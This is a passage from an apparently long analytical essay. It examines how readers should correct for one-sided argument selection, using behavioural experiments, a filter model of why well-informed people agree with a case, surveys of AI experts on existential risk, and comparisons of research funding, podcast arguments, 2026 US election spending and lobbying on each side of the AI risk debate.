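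Another test is to change the consequences of a mistake. *Bayes or Pascal?* (Rigoli, 2026) proposes that the mind first estimates how probable each hypothesis is, then unconsciously adopts the one with the highest expected payoff. In Rigoli's example, the evidence gives climate change a probability of only 20%. Believing in it is worth 10 if it is real and 2 if it is not, for an expected value of 3.6. If believing it is a hoax is worth only 2, the person sincerely believes in climate change. On this account, making mistakes more harmful should change what people believe, even if the evidence stays the same.

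Schwardmann and colleagues increased the prize for accurate answers from 5 to 50 euros in some rounds of the online tournaments. The gap on factual beliefs did not shrink. The gap on confidence fell from about 9 points to 5, but this could have been chance. These results fit Dorst's account slightly better than one in which debaters choose their beliefs for profit. However, the estimates are imprecise, and an extra 45 euros may not matter much to someone intent on winning a debate. Rigoli himself considers the wider question of how much motivation contributes to belief far from settled.

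The results of a one-sided search for arguments need correcting whether the searcher was hopeful, paid or just looking in one direction. For someone weighing those arguments, motive is mainly useful as a clue that the search was probably one-sided.

### Do listeners correct for it?

Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, tested whether people discount arguments that somebody has selected. Some participants read the arguments for only one side of a legal dispute. Others, called jurors, read both sides. The first group then predicted how many of the jurors had favoured the plaintiff. Their predictions leaned towards the side they had read, and they were more confident but generally less accurate than people who had read both sides.

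These readers could tell that they had read only one side of the lawsuit. Brenner and colleagues conclude that people compensate too little for missing information even when it is obviously missing. The participants could not have known the other side's arguments, but they could have moved their predictions closer to an even split and lowered their confidence.

In *Persuasion Bias in Science*, Degan, Li and Xie (2019) gave listeners enough information to calculate the right correction. Their experiment, at the CIRANO research centre in Montreal, used a simplified version of a game devised by Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen. Each of two bins held 50 balls, either all red or all blue with equal probability, and a project was worth one point for every red ball. A "researcher" opened one bin in front of an "evaluator", who either accepted the project and got its value or refused it and kept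 a fixed sum of 10, 40 or 70 points. The researcher got 100 points if the evaluator accepted and nothing otherwise.

In the first thirty rounds, the researcher picks a bin without knowing its colour. The project is then worth 75 points on average if the bin is red and 25 if it is blue. In the next thirty rounds, the computer first tells him the colour of one bin in private. His best strategy is to open that bin if it is red and the other one if it is blue. An evaluator who sees a blue bin can now infer that both bins are blue, so the project is worth nothing. If the evaluator sees a red bin, the project's average value is now 67 points instead of 75, because the researcher will show a red bin whenever there is one.

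This changes the correct decision in two situations: when the evaluator sees blue and would give up 10 points by accepting, and when she sees red and would give up 70. In both, she should always accept if the researcher picked blindly and never accept if he had inside information and used it well. Degan and colleagues ran the game with human researchers and with a computer that always followed the best strategy. The table shows how often evaluators accepted.

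| What the evaluator sees and gives up | Human researcher, blind pick | Human researcher, informed pick | Computer, blind pick | Computer, informed pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, 10 points | 60% | 43% | 88% | 37% |
| Red, 70 points | 51% | 46% | 65% | 46% |

Evaluators corrected in the right direction, but by far too little. With human researchers, neither drop was large enough to rule out chance. With the computer, where evaluators had no reason to doubt how it chose, both drops were large enough. This looks like weak evidence that people correct better when they know the selection rule. Each group had only 18 evaluators, and the two groups accepted at similar rates in the informed rounds. Most of the difference between the drops comes from the blind rounds, where the rule was irrelevant. The informed rounds also always came second, so some of the improvement may have been practice.

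Some of the apparent mistakes with human researchers were reasonable choices. The humans followed the best strategy only 84% of the time. By Degan and colleagues' formula, a blue bin from such a researcher is worth about 12 points, slightly more than the 10 that an evaluator gives up by accepting. An evaluator who assumed that the researcher always followed the best strategy would therefore have overcorrected. The computer did always follow it, so the 37% who accepted after a blue bin in its rounds gave up 10 points and got nothing in return.

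The researchers gained from the evaluators' incomplete correction. When evaluators had 70 points to lose, in theory inside information should have hurt the researcher, because a fully rational evaluator would stop trusting red bins and always refuse. Instead, the researcher's chance of approval rose from 29% to 34%. When evaluators had 40 points to lose, it rose from 59% to 65%. By contrast, with the ideal listeners in the previous section, a sender who searched harder gained nothing on average. Evaluators still did slightly better with informed researchers when they had 10 or 40 points to lose, because the choice of bin carried useful information, but they did worse when they had 70 to lose.

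Readers seem to have responded more rationally in one experiment. Bardolph and Coulson (2017), in *Belief Updating and Argument Evaluation*, asked 124 students their opinions on issues such as animal testing and the death penalty. Each student then read six arguments for a position on one issue, six against on another, and three of each on a third. The students rated arguments more highly when they already agreed with them. But their opinions moved towards whichever side they had read, whatever they had thought before, and hardly moved after a balanced set. Nobody became more extreme in the way theories of motivated reasoning predict, and Bardolph and Coulson conclude that the students updated in line with Bayesian principles.

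That conclusion is compatible with the other two studies, because Bardolph and Coulson asked only whether opinions moved in the direction of the arguments, while Brenner and colleagues asked whether they moved too far. The students learned which debate websites the arguments came from only after the experiment had ended. If they had known that those sites list points on both sides, and that the side they read had been chosen at random, they would have had good reason to expect equally good arguments on the other side and to change their opinions much less. They behaved as one would expect of people who take each argument at face value.

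Of the studies so far, the stick game in the previous section produced the best correction. Participants who expected contestants to lead with their strongest stick counted a weak one against the contestant. They knew each contestant's motive and the number of sticks, and predicting the contestants' choices first may have prompted them to think about selection. Brenner's readers had no such prompt and no way to work out what the missing arguments contained. The studies differ in too many other ways for us to be sure that this explains the results. If it does, asking "what would this person have shown me if the claim were false?" before reading an argument should help more than a general warning that the author is biased.

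## Why do the people who know an argument best usually believe it?

A reader who doubts that she can correct for how arguments were selected might instead ask what the best-informed people think. Their opinion often seems to settle the matter, because most people who have studied the case for a claim in depth believe it. Believers can then ask any doubter whether he has really engaged with the arguments.

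The economist Philip Trammell explained in a blog post why the people who know an argument best may agree with it whether or not its conclusion is true. His examples are the claims that AI safety research is the most valuable use of charitable money and that Sikhism is true. Noosphere89 (2025) quotes the core of the post and reuses its title, *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*

In Trammell's account, people hear a case in rounds. How compelling someone finds a round depends on its true strength plus a random error, which averages zero across people. Those who find the first round too weak leave. The rest think the subject is worth more of their time, raise their remaining objections, and hear a second round that responds to them. After a few rounds, most of the remaining people believe the claim, because only people who happened to be persuaded by the early arguments heard the later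 ones.

### A case with five steps

Suppose an argument has five steps, and each step independently persuades 80% of the people who hear it. A thousand people hear the first step, and anyone who rejects a step leaves.

| Step | People who hear it | People who reject it and leave | Share of hearers who end up believing the whole case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 33% |
| 2 | 800 | 160 | 41% |
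| 3 | 640 | 128 | 51% |
| 4 | 512 | 102 | 64% |
| 5 | 410 | 82 | 80% |

About 328 of the original thousand people accept all five steps, and they make up four-fifths of those who heard the last one. An observer who consults only people who heard the last step will therefore find a large majority in favour, although about two-thirds of the thousand rejected the case at some step.

To the 328 believers, each of the 672 doubters seems to have made a strange mistake. One doubter rejects step two and another accepts step two but rejects step four, though each step is accepted by four in five of the people who hear it. The doubters don't share an objection either, since no more than 30% of them reject the same step. Believers can truthfully say that most people who know the arguments agree with them, and that most people who have considered any particular doubter's objection think it is wrong.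 Trammell calls this an "extremely secure-feeling position".

The believers mistakenly treat agreement with each step as agreement with the whole argument. If each of the five steps had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true would be only 33%.

The filter is stronger if some people are generally more receptive than others. Suppose half the audience accepts each step with probability 95% and the other half with probability 65%, so 80% of the audience still accepts the first step on average. Now 90% of those who hear the fifth step believe the whole case, because most of the less receptive half has already left. In a comment under Noosphere89's post, Charlie Steiner preferred a model in which people meet all the arguments at different rates and eventually leave because they are fed up with the whole subject, rather than over a particular step. Steiner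 thought the result would be much the same.

### When informed people really do see more

The case might also be true, with later steps that answer the doubts left by earlier ones. Suppose 1,000 people start, and after each of the first four steps 20% of those remaining leave because they are busy, not because they disagree. They leave with doubts that the later steps would have resolved. About 410 people hear the whole case, and 80% of them are convinced.

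This produces the same 328 believers, 82 people who heard everything and still disagree, and 590 who left earlier and don't believe. An observer who only counts the people in each group cannot tell the two situations apart. But if somebody had made all 1,000 people listen to the end, about 328 would have been convinced in the first situation and 800 in the second.

Noosphere89 thinks the two are especially hard to tell apart in fields where a few people are far more able than the rest. In such a field, a small group with an extreme view may be right while almost everyone else fails to follow its reasoning, or it may be wrong because of the filter.

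Even when people leave because they disagree, the number who stay can be evidence. Suppose each of the five steps persuades 85% of hearers if the case is true and 75% if it is false. Someone picked at random from the original thousand would end up a believer 44% of the time if the case is true and 24% if it is false, so that person's belief has a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. For someone picked from those who heard the fifth step, the figures are 85% and 75%, a ratio of only 1.1. Most of the evidence is in how many people left before the fifth step, which nobody records.

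Three kinds of data would help to separate the explanations. The best would come from randomly chosen people who hear the whole case, whatever they think of the beginning. Compulsory education comes fairly close to this. A biology student learns the evidence for evolution because it will be on the exam, even if the first lecture didn't impress her. Agreement among biologists is therefore much better evidence for evolution than agreement among people who have spent years studying Sikh scripture is for Sikhism, since most of those people probably began as Sikhs.

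Paying people to read everything can also keep doubters from dropping out. If the paid readers end up agreeing with the volunteers, the volunteers' agreement probably did not come from that filter alone. A later section describes forecasters whom researchers paid to study the case for AI existential risk.

People who changed their minds late are informative too, because they had already passed through most of the filter. If deep study reveals that a claim is true, well-read doubters should become believers more often than well-read believers become doubters. Testing this requires counting both groups, which is difficult when a movement celebrates its converts and loses touch with people who drift away.

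### What surveys of AI experts show

Researchers who have thought more about advanced AI seem somewhat more worried about it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler et al., 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues. Those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the issue gave a median probability of 9% that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about it. Grace and colleagues note that thinking about a subject presumably improves predictions, but that people may also think about it because they are already concerned.

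The difference is also less reliable than it looks. On a related question about the long-run effects of human-level AI, the median probability of "extremely bad" outcomes was 5% in both groups. But in another table in the same paper, 71% of those who had thought more and 34% of those who had thought less gave such outcomes more than a 10% chance. A group's median can't be 5% if 71% of its members answered above 10%, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

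Thinking about a subject is different from knowing the arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe), Field (2025) asked AI experts about both their knowledge and their beliefs. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a major machine learning conference, and 111 responded. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

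Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. One of the safety ideas was instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding shutdown. Another was scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Respondents also rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

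Many of the experts knew little about the safety ideas. For example, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. The least concerned respondents tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. Among those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

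That may be right, but Trammell's filter would produce the same pattern. An engineer who finds the idea of a power-seeking AI silly has no reason to learn the vocabulary of people who study it, while one who finds it plausible will probably pick up that vocabulary within a few months. On this explanation, the lack of concern causes the ignorance rather than resulting from it. A survey that measures both at once cannot show which came first.

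The link was weak. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The safety researchers may account for much of this correlation. There were at most about ten, mainly from a single fellowship that also funded the survey, and they both knew the ideas and rejected the statement far more firmly than anyone else. They had also chosen to work on the problem, so they are the group most affected by selection.

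The survey's result also depends heavily on what counts as being informed. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning than the others. A sceptic could cite this as evidence that people who understand the technology worry less, but a similar filter could also explain it. People who fear AI may choose not to build it for a living, leaving engineering jobs to those who were never very alarmed.

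Field's survey included a small experiment that could separate the explanations. Each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three warned about AI or other powerful technologies, and the fourth was a magazine article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the data were too weak to show that the texts had any effect. This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments. But the readings took less than five minutes. Only 87 people got past that part of the survey, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

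Opinions moved more after a longer exposure, though this study had no random assignment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after an hour-long event at Harvard. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, summarised its argument, and the physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him. The 89 people who answered both surveys estimated the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment if companies develop AI largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from about 51% to 57%.

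The size of the change depended on what people already knew:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers' views shifted most, as we would expect if hearing the arguments makes people more concerned, since the others had already heard them. But then the familiar groups should also have arrived more worried than the newcomers, and Kestin and Soares found no significant relationship between familiarity and estimated risk before the event. By the end, the newcomers were more worried than the people who knew the subject well. One possible reason is that newcomers accept a skilled advocate's case at full strength, while people who have also read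 the replies discount it. The evidence for this is weak, because there were only ten self-described experts, two of whom changed their answers.

The audience was self-selected, since people had chosen to attend a talk with that title, which helps to explain an average of 51% before anyone had spoken. Of the 129 people who filled in the first survey, 40 did not fill in the second, and Kestin and Soares left them out of the main analysis. If some of those 40 were unimpressed and went home early, the average change is too high. There was also no comparison group, and one of the two researchers was the speaker.

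### Are bad rebuttals evidence?

Some believers have a better reason for confidence than their peers' agreement. Raemon, commenting under Noosphere89's post, described at first holding back from accepting the case for AI risk because it was complicated and a clever arguer might have made it sound convincing even if it were false. Over four years, reading the critics helped change his mind. They had engaged with the arguments, but badly, and many did not seem to understand or address the main points.

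This inference is legitimate, and it uses information that a count of believers leaves out. But as with the no alternatives argument, the lack of a good objection supports a claim only if capable people have looked hard for one.

On Trammell's account, the people best able to refute step four of an argument may have stopped following it at step one and never addressed step four. Noosphere89 accepts that bad rebuttals should raise one's confidence in an argument, but thinks this filtering is usually so strong that they can raise it only a little.

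A weak opening can even reduce criticism of the rest of a case. Noosphere89 quotes another commenter, 1a3orn, who compares this to an email scam whose absurd story drives away everyone except the people likely to pay. In the five-step example, suppose the first step persuades only 20% of hearers instead of 80%. The number of people who reject one of the later steps falls from 472 to 118, yet 80% of those who hear the fifth step, and so know the case best, still believe all of it. According to 1a3orn, belief systems can develop this way without anyone intending it, because those that lose their critics early are more likely to survive.

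Raemon's inference is therefore strongest when it rests on critics who heard the whole argument. In the example, these are the 82 people who rejected the last of the five steps. Their objections deserve more attention than those of the 200 who left at the start. Raemon has since found some critics who engage with most of the real points. None persuaded him that the risk is small, though he thinks some offer perspectives that might change what people should do about it.

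## Which side of the AI risk debate has put in more effort?

Which side has put in more effort depends on the arena. People concerned about AI risk have worked longer and more deeply on research and long-form argument. On one large podcast, the two sides are nearly even. In politics, the companies and investors who want light regulation have the largest political funds and the most lobbyists, although groups that want stricter rules had spent more on candidates by mid-2026.

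These comparisons mix two kinds of effort, which mislead a reader in different ways. People who look for arguments increase n, the number of attempts from which they can pick the best. People who pay to broadcast an argument don't change n, but they make the public more likely to hear it, perhaps repeatedly. A reader can correct for repetition by counting each argument once, but that does not correct for a longer search. The two kinds overlap when campaigners test several versions of a message and broadcast the most effective one, because testing is also a search, though mainly for better presentation.

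### Research and long-form argument

In 2023 the forecaster Nuño Sempere wrote that very high estimates of AI existential risk, such as 80% by 2070, made him uneasy. One reason he gave was that a small, intelligent community had spent a lot of time producing convincing arguments about the danger, while no community had worked as hard on arguments against it. He still put the risk at around 10%.

He quoted a fellow forecaster who compared the situation to Christian apologetics. Far more people defend Christianity full-time than attack it full-time, so even a fair-minded listener may conclude that the defenders have the better case. Similarly, as in Trammell's account, people who find the case for AI risk absurd usually work on something else. People concerned about AI risk might easily rebut the reasons these skeptics would give today, but the skeptics' case might be much more competitive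 after years of work. The same forecaster pointed out that defenders of evolution had also accumulated many replies to creationists, so an effort gap does not show that the harder-working side is wrong.

Sempere added that newcomers tend to have their own reasons for rejecting the case, so an experienced advocate can answer them one at a time. Each doubter argues alone against a community's pooled work, and nobody combines the doubters' objections into a single opposing case.

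In a long reply, a commenter who thinks the risk is very high made three main points. First, people may have put more total effort into arguing against AI risk than for it, but that effort was shallower. People find different arguments when they are trying to win a water-cooler dispute or write a popular editorial than when they work on the question full-time. Second, people who are worried about AI look for flaws in their own arguments more than people who defend it do. Third, the field is old and both sides have already done a lot of work. Even if ten times as much effort goes into finding new reasons to worry as new reasons to relax, the imbalance matters much less for the thousandth argument than for the tenth.

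The first point is largely a concession to Sempere, whose claim was about sustained work. The second is plausible, but people who look for flaws in a case they already accept have still been convinced by it.

The third point is the strongest, although returns to search diminish only slowly in the bell-curve model described earlier. It also assumes that both sides are well past their first hundred serious attempts, and Sempere doubts that one of them is. He also notes that many of the early arguments were about designs quite unlike today's systems, which learn from huge amounts of data, and he is unsure which of the old concerns still apply. Whenever the technology changes, both sides have new arguments to look for, and the side with more full-time people can find them sooner.

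### Money and staff since 2023

Funding for AI safety has grown rapidly since that exchange. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy that pays for much of the field, committed $168 million to technical safety, security and training new people in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it expected to commit more than $1 billion that year, about six times the 2024 figure. It had committed $352 million in August alone.

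Other funders are growing too. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) reports that Longview directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 total, and that Macroscopic Ventures plans to donate $100 million this year. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years.

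Staff numbers are smaller and less certain. In September 2025, an analyst used organisations' websites to count about 1,100 full-time AI safety workers, roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and similar work. The same analyst had estimated 400 for 2022. Readers who knew the field objected that the 2025 count missed Chinese groups and academics who do not call their work AI safety, and that it included all the staff at some broad institutes where only a fraction work on advanced AI.

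Safety research has also moved into the mainstream. In an automated classification of almost 56,000 papers accepted at the three main machine learning conferences, safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. About one in six of the 2026 safety papers with available full text had an identifiable link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder. The true proportion with such links may be higher because some are hard to detect, but a great deal of this work now comes from outside the community Sempere described.

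Most of the money and papers in AI safety go to work other than arguing that the risk is high. Of 2,328 safety papers, the largest group, 657, is about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), and another 457 are about training models to behave as intended. Only 34 are about scheming and deception, and 8 about strategy and forecasting. Inventing a better training method doesn't show that AI will cause a catastrophe, and may make one less likely. Experiments on whether models deceive their users can find that they do or that they don't. The long-form case for existential risk appears mainly in books, essays and online forums, which a count of conference papers leaves out.

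There seems to be no comparable tally of people whose job is to argue that existential risk is low. Many people argue this, but usually alongside another job and for incompatible reasons. Some expect AI to go well and want companies to build it faster. Others are fierce critics of those companies. For example, *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) cites Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's book *The AI Con* for the view that talk of extinction distracts from more immediate harms such as job losses and misinformation. The two groups are unlikely to share funding or improve each other's drafts.

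Sempere's claim about sustained work therefore still looks right, and the gap in the number of full-time people has probably widened. It is much less clear how much the gap in arguments has widened, since most of the new people are doing work other than making arguments.

### Both sides on one podcast

Koçak and colleagues give an unusually direct count of what the public hears. Their study, first posted in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, covers nearly all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, which run from April 2018 to March 2026. The podcast features long interviews, many with AI researchers and executives.

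Two language models independently summarised what each guest had said about the effects of AI, then listed the guest's conclusions and the premises behind each, including unstated premises. A third model compared the two versions with the source and settled on a final version. This produced 1,943 conclusions. Of the 209 about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral.

Of the conclusions that took a side, 55% were pessimistic. The balance depends on the topic. On AI's effect on jobs, optimistic conclusions outnumbered pessimistic ones 66 to 36.

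Pessimistic conclusions also had slightly more support, with an average of 5.85 premises across all topics, compared with 5.47 for optimistic ones. Koçak and colleagues found that a difference remained after they controlled for the topic, the date and the guest's profession and gender. They suggest that pessimists on this podcast may have felt a need to argue at greater length, which would make sense if they expected disbelief. But the difference is only about 7%, and a longer argument is not necessarily better.

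The number of different arguments the guests used is the most useful measure of how much each side has searched. Koçak and colleagues grouped chains of reasoning that relied on the same causal mechanism. For existential risk, this gave 38 mechanisms for one side and 32 for the other. The most common pessimistic mechanism, in which a misaligned superintelligence pursues goals that leave no room for humans, appeared in 14 chains from 12 speakers. The most common optimistic one, that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, appeared in 10 chains from 10 speakers. Both sides used a variety of arguments, and neither had a much larger set than the other.

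All of this comes from one podcast, whose host decides whom to invite and what to ask. A different host could have produced a different ratio from the same population of experts. The count also gives a passing remark the same weight as a conclusion that someone defended for an hour, and a frequent guest can contribute many times.

The premise counts have another weakness. For 76% of all conclusions, the models had to supply at least one premise that the guest had left implicit. Two human reviewers checked 200 chains, found nothing invented, and had no reservations about 196 of them. But the gap is only 0.38 premises, so it could partly depend on how readily the models fill in what optimists and pessimists leave unsaid.

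### Money in the 2026 US elections

Most of the money in the 2026 US elections went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts for or against candidates as long as they do not coordinate with them. The two main AI networks are Leading the Future and Public First.

Leading the Future started in August 2025. Stan's (2026) *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* reports that it wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* reports that the group announced it had raised more than $125 million in total.

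Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, launched some months later to oppose it. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, received $20 million from Anthropic. In late June 2026, Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported the group's claim to have raised more than $80 million.

Which side looks richer depends on what one counts. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, splits spending by side, using a tracker run by the publication Transformer. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports the money still in the bank. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, adds individuals' gifts to safety groups' spending. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis for The Intercept, covers only the two networks.

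| Source | Date | What it counts | Light-regulation side | Safety side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogelberg | 26 June | Spending by AI super PACs so far | $22 million | Nearly $28 million |
| Axios | End of June | Cash left in the main super PACs | $31.5 million | About $2.5 million |
| Curi | 14 October | Spending by safety groups and individual donors | Not counted | $48 million |
| Sledge | 29 October | Spending by the two networks in primaries | $50.7 million for both together | |
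| Stan | 5 November | AI super PAC spending on House and Senate seats | $79 million for both together | |

The first two rows are days apart, but the safety side is slightly ahead in one and behind by more than twelve to one in the other. Both can be correct, because safety groups had just emptied their accounts by spending heavily on a single primary in New York. The bank balances also leave out Public First Action, since nonprofits of its kind don't report cash the way super PACs do. On the other side, the $31.5 million excludes $20 million that Leading the Future had just moved to two affiliates.

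Even within that New York primary, spending totals depend heavily on the definitions used. Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Rogelberg counts $19 million from safety groups supporting Bores and $8 million from Leading the Future opposing him, a total of $27 million. Sledge finds $21.3 million in spending by the two main networks. Stan reports about $15 million by Public First and more than $8.1 million by Leading the Future.

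None of these sources splits the final $79 million by side. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and Sledge calculates that only 5% of the networks' direct spending went to contested general election races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts crypto and AI super PACs together at $250 million, about $170 million of it from crypto. That leaves about $80 million for AI, so quoting the combined figure as AI money roughly triples the amount.

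The amount a group announces can also differ greatly from the amount it spends. Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* found no spending in federal or state records by Innovation Council Action, a group that had promised a $100 million campaign in favour of AI. Federal trackers can also miss some spending. Meta put $45 million into a super PAC to fight state AI bills, and Axios reports another $65 million for two more super PACs.

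Very little of this spending went into finding arguments, and much of it was not about existential risk. Safety groups also tell voters about children, jobs and the environment, while their opponents talk about competition with China. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the spending is partly meant as a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future warns them that it will target those who push for regulation without the industry, and Public First promises to support those who do, but neither the threat nor the promise gives politicians new information about AI.

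### Corporate lobbying

Companies dominate the available lobbying figures. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) found that 11 large technology firms and their main trade associations spent $41.8 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. In the second quarter, six of those firms paid 324 lobbyists, about two for every three members of Congress. Meta spent nearly $6 million that quarter, Alphabet $5.3 million and Microsoft about $3 million. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta again spent the most among large technology firms in the third quarter, at $5.9 million.

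These totals cover everything the firms lobby on, including online child safety. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) counts only AI-related work. It found that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from this work in 2025, well above what AI super PACs spent on House and Senate races in the whole 2026 election cycle.

Lobbying by AI developers is smaller but growing fast. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, reports in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier and 23% more than in the second quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for the same three companies total only $4.4 million. The Project On Government Oversight apparently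 counts more kinds of spending, so comparing its third-quarter figure with Issue One's second-quarter figure would overstate the growth.

Not all of this lobbying belongs on the sceptical side. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter, more than OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists AI safety standards and export controls among the main subjects of Anthropic's lobbying. A company can also oppose a particular bill without holding any view on extinction.

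Brendan Steinhauser, who heads a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, told the watchdog group that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". That is wrong about election spending, where safety groups had outspent their opponents by June. It is closer to the truth about lobbying, but even there he leaves out Anthropic. People on each side have a reason to say they are outspent, because it helps them raise money and gives them an excuse if they lose. Public First Action's organisers attributed their fundraising surge to a backlash against the other side's spending.

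### What each side has to gain

The most obvious motive is revenue. Companies and investors earn more if they can build and sell AI without delay, and rules meant to prevent a catastrophe could delay them. This gives them a reason to look for arguments that the danger is small, distant or manageable, and gives thousands of their employees a reason to hope those arguments are right.

People concerned about AI risk also have livelihoods at stake. If the world became convinced that AI posed no existential risk, most of Coefficient Giving's safety grants would lose their purpose, and so would many of the jobs they pay for. A researcher who depends on such a grant may hesitate to publish an argument that the field is unnecessary. Curi reports that the philanthropy has close ties to many top AI executives, especially at Anthropic, so money for safety research is not fully separate from the industry.

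The social pressure to take one side depends on where people live and work. Sempere felt pressure in his own circle to accept a famous reply to a sceptical argument without weighing it, and he found it suspicious that people's estimates of the risk rise when they move to the San Francisco Bay Area. The commenter who disagreed with him thought wider society put more pressure on people to dismiss the risk, because the idea of AI killing everyone sounds like science fiction. Both may be right, since a young researcher in Berkeley could lose friends by dismissing the risk, while a professor elsewhere could lose colleagues' respect by taking it seriously.

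Fear can motivate a lot of unpaid work, and it is probably the main reason people worried about AI risk have argued at such length. But it can also make people avoid the subject, or welcome any argument that lets them stop worrying.

Some donors give mainly because the other side acted first. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that he began giving to politicians after he saw Leading the Future's early fundraising. Donors in general told her that their main worry was that industry money would silence candidates. In politics, effort on one side can prompt effort on the other, which helps explain why the election totals are closer than the two sides' wealth would suggest. The same does not seem to have happened in long-form argument, where sceptics do not hire research staff in response to a new book about extinction.

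Companies that both sell AI and warn about it are the hardest to classify. Anthropic develops some of the most capable models, gives money to a group that wants stricter rules, and lobbies for safety standards. It may sincerely fear the technology and accept some commercial cost by saying so. In that case, it probably wouldn't give the same warnings if it privately thought the risk was small, which makes them stronger evidence than warnings from a group that exists to give them. Less generously, it may give the warnings because they advertise how powerful its products are and because strict rules would burden smaller rivals more. It would then probably say the same even if it privately thought the risk was small.

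A company's employees can also disagree with its leaders. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI. Curi names an OpenAI researcher among the donors to the safety side, and staff at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million to Public First's super PAC. A reader who counts everything from OpenAI as one side's effort will therefore misclassify some of it.

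### How much do these figures reveal about n?

Money is a poor guide to how many separate arguments each side has tried. Coefficient Giving expects its 2026 commitments to AI safety to be more than four times the combined total of what lobbyists earned from AI in 2025 and what AI super PACs spent on Congress. But most of that money will pay for technical research, and a sixfold increase in grants does not produce six times as many ideas about whether AI is dangerous. The funders also complain that they have too few people to decide where the money should go.

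Staff numbers are a little better, because a person who works on a question for years will probably try more arguments than one who writes a single column. They support the view that n is larger for the concerned in long-form argument, but we can't tell from them whether it is twice or fifty times as large, because nobody knows what fraction of those 1,100 people work full-time on that question.

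The podcast comes closest to providing a count of ideas, but it gives only a minimum. Guests on each side used at least 32 distinct mechanisms, so each side must have considered at least that many. If the concerned side had tried 320 ideas and kept one in ten, while the sceptical side had tried 64 and kept half, both would present 32. Listeners would hear two equally varied cases, even though one side had tried five times as many ideas.

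Election and lobbying figures help show which arguments a person is likely to have heard already, but they are almost useless for estimating n, the number of attempts. A member of Congress has probably heard the companies' case far more often than a regular reader of AI safety forums has, while that reader has probably seen a version of the case for concern that someone spent years improving. They need different corrections, even if they are weighing the same question. All of this assumes that the number of attempts is the right thing to correct for, which some critics of the whole approach dispute.

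## When is it a mistake to discount the side that argued more?

A valid mathematical proof is just as good if its author tried a thousand other approaches first. Failed attempts weaken most arguments because a long search can turn up something that looks strong by luck, even for a false claim. But a false statement has no valid proof, so a reader who has checked every step can ignore how much more effort one side put in.

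### Arguments that readers can check

Yudkowsky explains the general principle in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and those arguments convince experts. An expert's belief is evidence because it suggests that good arguments exist. Someone who already knows the arguments in full has almost nothing left to learn from the expert's opinion:

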